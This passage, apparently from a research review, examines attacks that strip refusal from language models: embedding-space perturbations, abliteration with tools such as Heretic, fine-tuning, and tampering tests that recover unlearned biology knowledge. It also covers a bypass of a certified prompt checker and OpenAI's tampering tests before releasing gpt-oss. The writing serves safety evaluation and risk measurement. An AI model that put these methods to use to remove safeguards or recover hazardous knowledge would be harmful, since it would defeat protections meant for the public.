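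The objection that everything breaks if you push hard enough is also weaker when the attacker has little control. Deleting a single direction, or adding a vector computed from harmless instructions, gives far less control than optimising thousands of numbers for one request. Yet such a small change can stop a model refusing while leaving its other abilities mostly intact.

### What would separate the readings

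The attacks could mean that all of a network's behaviour is equally fragile, that only the behaviour added by fine-tuning is fragile, or that only refusal is. The view that fine-tuning puts a wrapper around the pretrained model's capabilities predicts the second. Most of the evidence against the first doesn't distinguish the second from the third.

Measuring how hard it is to break behaviours that have nothing to do with safety would help most. A researcher could train one model to refuse harmful requests and also, with the same method and number of examples, to follow some arbitrary harmless rule, such as always giving distances in kilometres. For each behaviour $b$, they would then look for the smallest perturbation that breaks it on half of the test prompts:

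$$\epsilon_b = \min\big\{\epsilon : \text{the best attack of radius } \epsilon \text{ breaks } b \text{ on half of the prompts}\big\}.$$

The perturbation has to be limited, because an unlimited one would break every behaviour and leave nothing to compare. If refusal and the kilometre rule break at about the same radius, the weakness isn't specific to safety. Also testing a behaviour learned in pretraining, such as answering in the language of the question, would show whether fine-tuned behaviours are easier to break. A rule such as refusing to discuss cooking would be another useful test, since it involves refusal but not harm.

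When researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the embeddings, models stopped refusing before they stopped making sense, so refusal seems to be more fragile than basic fluency. This counts against the simplest version of the first reading. But models learn fluency from pretraining on far more text than the fine-tuning that teaches them to refuse, so the comparison can't show whether safety training is more fragile than other fine-tuning.

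It also matters whether an attack makes the model comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If compliance takes a much smaller perturbation than refusal, the harmful requests that the model refuses lie close to the boundary between refusing and complying. If the two sizes are similar, the attacks show only that the model has such a boundary, as any classifier does.

Changing the training would give another kind of evidence. If training that reaches deeper into the reply raises $\epsilon$ for refusal and leaves it unchanged for the kilometre rule, then shallowness was part of the cause. Models resist prefilling better after training in stages, which suggests that shallowness does play a part, although prefilling is a text attack and far from the worst case.

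The cleanest control for the question of knowledge is a model whose developers filtered the relevant material out of its pretraining data. An attack should still make this model comply. If its answers are wrong but an ordinary aligned model answers correctly under the same attack, the difference must come from what the ordinary model had learned. If both answer correctly, the attack is supplying the answers and the second premise fails.

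## Continuous attacks as a test of open-weight models

Schwinn and colleagues argue that embedding-space attacks add to the danger posed by fine-tuning because their attack takes less compute and succeeds more often. The comparison matters because anyone who can perturb a model's embeddings can also retrain the model, and a short fine-tuning run can permanently remove refusal.

### Fine-tuning as the alternative

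They compared their universal embedding attack on Llama 2 with a version of the model they fine-tuned on 100 red-teaming conversations, using the same held-out half of HarmBench's standard behaviours. Fine-tuning took 50 iterations to reach an attack success rate of 88.8%. The embedding attack matched that after 9 iterations and reached 91.6% after 20. It also needed much less memory, apparently about a quarter as much, although the paper gives only "25%" in brackets, which could mean a quarter less.

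The difference in success rate, 2.8 percentage points, is too small to mean much. It amounts to about two behaviours if the held-out half contained 80, which is likely because the 96.25% reported for one of the circuit-breaker models is exactly 77 out of 80.

The number of iterations is also a poor measure of computation. Each fine-tuning iteration processed ten conversations per GPU, while each iteration of the universal attack, according to its formula, averages the loss over all the training requests. If there were about 80 requests, nine iterations processed about 720. The whole fine-tuning run processed 500 conversations if it used one GPU, or 2,000 if it used four. Schwinn and colleagues don't say which, and they give no running times for this comparison.

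Schwinn and colleagues' experiment covers one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method, and a different setup can reverse the result. When Che and colleagues used embedding attacks and fine-tuning to recover unlearned knowledge from Llama 3 8B, their embedding attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes. They list 1 to 16 of each for fine-tuning, although their appendix includes runs of up to 50 steps. A fine-tuning pass could cover a batch of 64 examples, so the real gap in computation is smaller than the counts suggest. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that embedding attacks require fewer resources than fine-tuning. Schwinn and colleagues' result supports the narrower claim that on Llama 2 an attacker could get about the same compliance without changing the weights, using less memory and no examples of harmful replies.

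Unlike an embedding attack, fine-tuning also produces an ordinary model file that works in any chat software, and it can teach the model new skills. So the critic is mostly right about the added danger. An embedding attack may save some effort for a person with a small GPU and a few questions, but it gives them little they couldn't get by fine-tuning the model.

### Removing refusal from published weights

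An attacker can also edit the refusal direction out of the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did, which is usually called abliteration. Dubey and colleagues tested a related attack that removes refusal directions while the model runs. Its success rate averaged 93.7% over six models, compared with 81.0% for the *Soft Prompt Threats* embedding attack. On Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 92% and 58%, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B the embedding attack was ahead by one point. Switching off neurons associated with refusal had an average success rate of 91.3%. The embedding attack is therefore not always the most effective way to break an open-weight model.

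People have used weight edits on a large scale. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, counts over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. Other counts cover every method of removing refusal, including fine-tuning:

| Source | Models or repositories | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | 11,598 | Uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face |
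| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) | 8,608 | Repositories of models with modified safety behaviour |
| 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) | 3,471 | Original uncensored models, January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of uncensored models, same period |

The totals differ partly because the researchers included different models. The most downloaded model in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral's own base model, which didn't need uncensoring. 10a Labs separated original models from copies and found that three accounts had made 52% of the copies. The copies are in different accounts and on different sites, so removing the original from Hugging Face doesn't make the model unavailable.

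Much of the recent growth comes from Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards.

There is less evidence about what people do with these models, because they run on private computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs attributes this to easier installation rather than a larger supply of models. Michigan Public gives anecdotal examples, including a user on a cybercrime forum who recommended Heretic to somebody planning scam calls, and a person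 in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. These reports show supply and some malicious intent, but they don't measure how much harm the models have caused.

Heretic's developer has reported that removing a direction often fails on the latest models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this with 972 harmful prompts on five pairs of older and newer releases, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. After edits that remove one or more directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After an edit that optimises the weights without looking for a direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above, so newer models are not uniformly harder to edit. The result could also depend on the prompts used for a single pair. The newer Gemma seemed more resistant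 to direction-based edits because of one collection of malicious-code requests, but it was less resistant on the public prompt sets.

These edits can affect more than refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model on a decision task. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, yet the edited Gemma expressed less confidence than the original, and the edited Qwen expressed more. Researchers who test an abliterated model therefore can't assume that it differs from the original only in how often it refuses.

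### Tampering as a way to measure risk

Even if continuous attacks add little danger, they may help a developer estimate risk. Someone who tests a model with text finds only the attacks they think of. Let $a_{\text{found}}$ be the success of the best text attack they found, and $a^*$ the success of the best one that exists. The first can't exceed the second, so text testing gives a lower bound on the risk, while a cautious developer wants an upper bound. Che and colleagues propose using an attack on the activations or weights to estimate one:

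$$a_{\text{found}} \;\le\; a^* \;\overset{?}{\le}\; a_{\text{tamper}}.$$

An estimate is conservative if the second inequality holds. Nothing guarantees this, so the researchers checked it using text attacks that the models had not been trained against. These attacks stood in for ones that nobody has invented yet.

All their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained 64 of them to forget hazardous biology, using eight unlearning methods and saving eight versions from each, and added one published model. They attacked each model with five text-based attacks, including GCG, PAIR and a handwritten prompt, and six tampering attacks. One tampering attack perturbed the embeddings, one perturbed a single hidden layer, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, one on unrelated Wikipedia text and two on biology papers.

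They measured success by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The table covers six of the eight methods and shows the best version of each. Representation Rerouting is the method behind circuit breakers, and TAR trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. ELM trains a model to imitate one that never learned the subject.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
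|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Under the best tampering attack, the model treated with Representation Rerouting scored almost as well as the original, although a developer who saw only the text results would conclude that the method had removed nearly all of the knowledge. TAR was the only method that resisted the attacks, but it impaired the model's fluency, so its resistance has little practical value.

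The table also includes an independent test of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that adding LAT to unlearning made the knowledge harder to recover. In the table, the best tampering attack closed 70% of the gap to the original model for RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT. This gives no sign that LAT helped, though it compares only one version of each model, and the two tests used different models and attacks.

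Fine-tuning was the most effective attack. For six of the eight methods, one fine-tuning step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. This result, like that of Sheshadri and colleagues' retraining on two passages, suggests that the models still contained the knowledge.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a text attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These results support using fine-tuning for a conservative estimate of what text attacks can do. However, the paper's abstract makes this claim about model tampering in general, while the evidence comes from fine-tuning. The embedding attack's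 perturbations were limited in size, so the inclusion argument gives no reason to expect that attack to cover every text attack.

Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed embeddings or hidden layers also tended to be more vulnerable to the five text attacks. The correlations with vulnerability to the institute's attack were weaker, and only those for deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text were still clear.

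Even the clear correlations have less support than 65 independent points would provide, because the eight versions saved during one training run resemble one another. The sample is closer to eight independent models than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points aren't independent and treat their p-values only as a rough guide.

They also asked whether tampering attacks improve a forecast based on text attacks. When they predicted the worst text result from four attacks, forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.77 if all four were text attacks and 0.83 if some were tampering attacks (about 59% and 69% of variance explained). When they predicted average vulnerability to text attacks instead, tampering attacks gave no consistent improvement. Tampering attacks therefore seem to help more with predicting rare, severe failures than typical ones. The test may understate their benefit,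 because the text attacks correlate closely with each other (0.78 to 0.97).

The researchers tested jailbreaks on only nine models and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of the five text attacks. Fine-tuning beat the best text attack on eight of the nine, and the exception was a model already trained to comply with everything. But tampering did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack by Haize Labs. A risk estimate based on tampering can therefore be conservative for single prompts but too low for a user who persists over several turns. Tampering's success did correlate with Cascade's across the nine models, so tampering may still help identify which models are more vulnerable.

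### When the estimates mislead

For a model that users can reach only through an interface, tampering may greatly overstate the risk. If the best possible text attack on the Representation Rerouting model scored close to the 28% that Che and colleagues found, the 66% estimate from tampering would be conservative but not very useful. Relying on tampering results could also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Representation Rerouting did better than RMU under text attacks and worse under tampering, so the right choice depends on whether users will have the weights.

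Scoring is another source of error. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this because they have correct answers, but most jailbreak tests rely on a judge. Young cites a comparison with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Searching for refusal phrases scored 0.37, the WildGuard classifier 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81. In Young's own tests, phrase searches matched WildGuard on average but differed from it by about 7 percentage points on a typical model, enough to change the result of a close comparison.

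An accurate count of compliant replies can still overstate what an attacker gains. In one study that Young cites, an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. An evaluation of dangerous capability needs to measure task performance, because an ASR measures only compliance.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the attack itself may be bad. The standard difference-of-means edit made Gemma 4 31B refuse more often than before. Young classifies this as a failed edit, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence of strong safety training. Schwinn and colleagues warned about this problem in 2023, noting that researchers had broken most defences for image classifiers after publication, often with existing standard attacks. They also bypassed a new language-model defence with a mathematical guarantee. The defence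 checked every part of a prompt for a harmful instruction, so they replaced the harmful words with vague ones and optimised the rest of the prompt to produce a harmful reply. The guarantee held only if the prompt contained an instruction that the checker could recognise as harmful.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack usually breaks models known to be vulnerable. Suppose a robust model always resists. If the attack breaks 90% of vulnerable models, only 10% of them survive it, so a failed attack multiplies the odds that a model is robust by $1/0.1 = 10$. If it breaks half of them, a failed attack only doubles the odds. Testers should therefore also run the attack on a model with known weaknesses and report the result.

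### Use in release decisions

OpenAI ran model tampering tests before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers first trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% while preserving its abilities. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

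Testing only the released model would have understated its capability in biology. It scored zero on one test because it refused to answer, but after the additional training it scored above the human experts. Across the biology tests, the modified model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

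OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that tests of an open-weight model should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results of tests on a modified model and concluded that it did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model".

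OpenAI also based its decision on a comparison with other open-weight models, which suggested that gpt-oss would add little biological risk. OpenAI didn't give those models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. The tests may still have missed what a more inventive attacker, or one with more resources, could do.

This release decision clearly relied partly on tests of tampering by fine-tuning. It doesn't show that a developer has relied on embedding-space attacks or residual-stream interventions. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks.

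Official involvement has been more general. Two co-authors of Che and colleagues' paper list the UK AI Security Institute as an affiliation, but the paper is research and does not set a testing requirement. Michigan Public reports that the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, recommended evaluating models for potential harm before release. A developer could follow that recommendation by testing with text prompts alone.

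The developer of an open-weight model can assume that somebody will remove its refusals, and the main question is what the model can do afterwards. Fine-tuning is a better test of this than a continuous attack because it can also improve the model's skills. Embedding attacks are better suited to quick checks during development, when a team wants to know whether a new safety method has removed knowledge or only hidden it, without retraining every version. The team can reject the method if an attack recovers the knowledge, but they still have to try fine-tuning if it doesn't.
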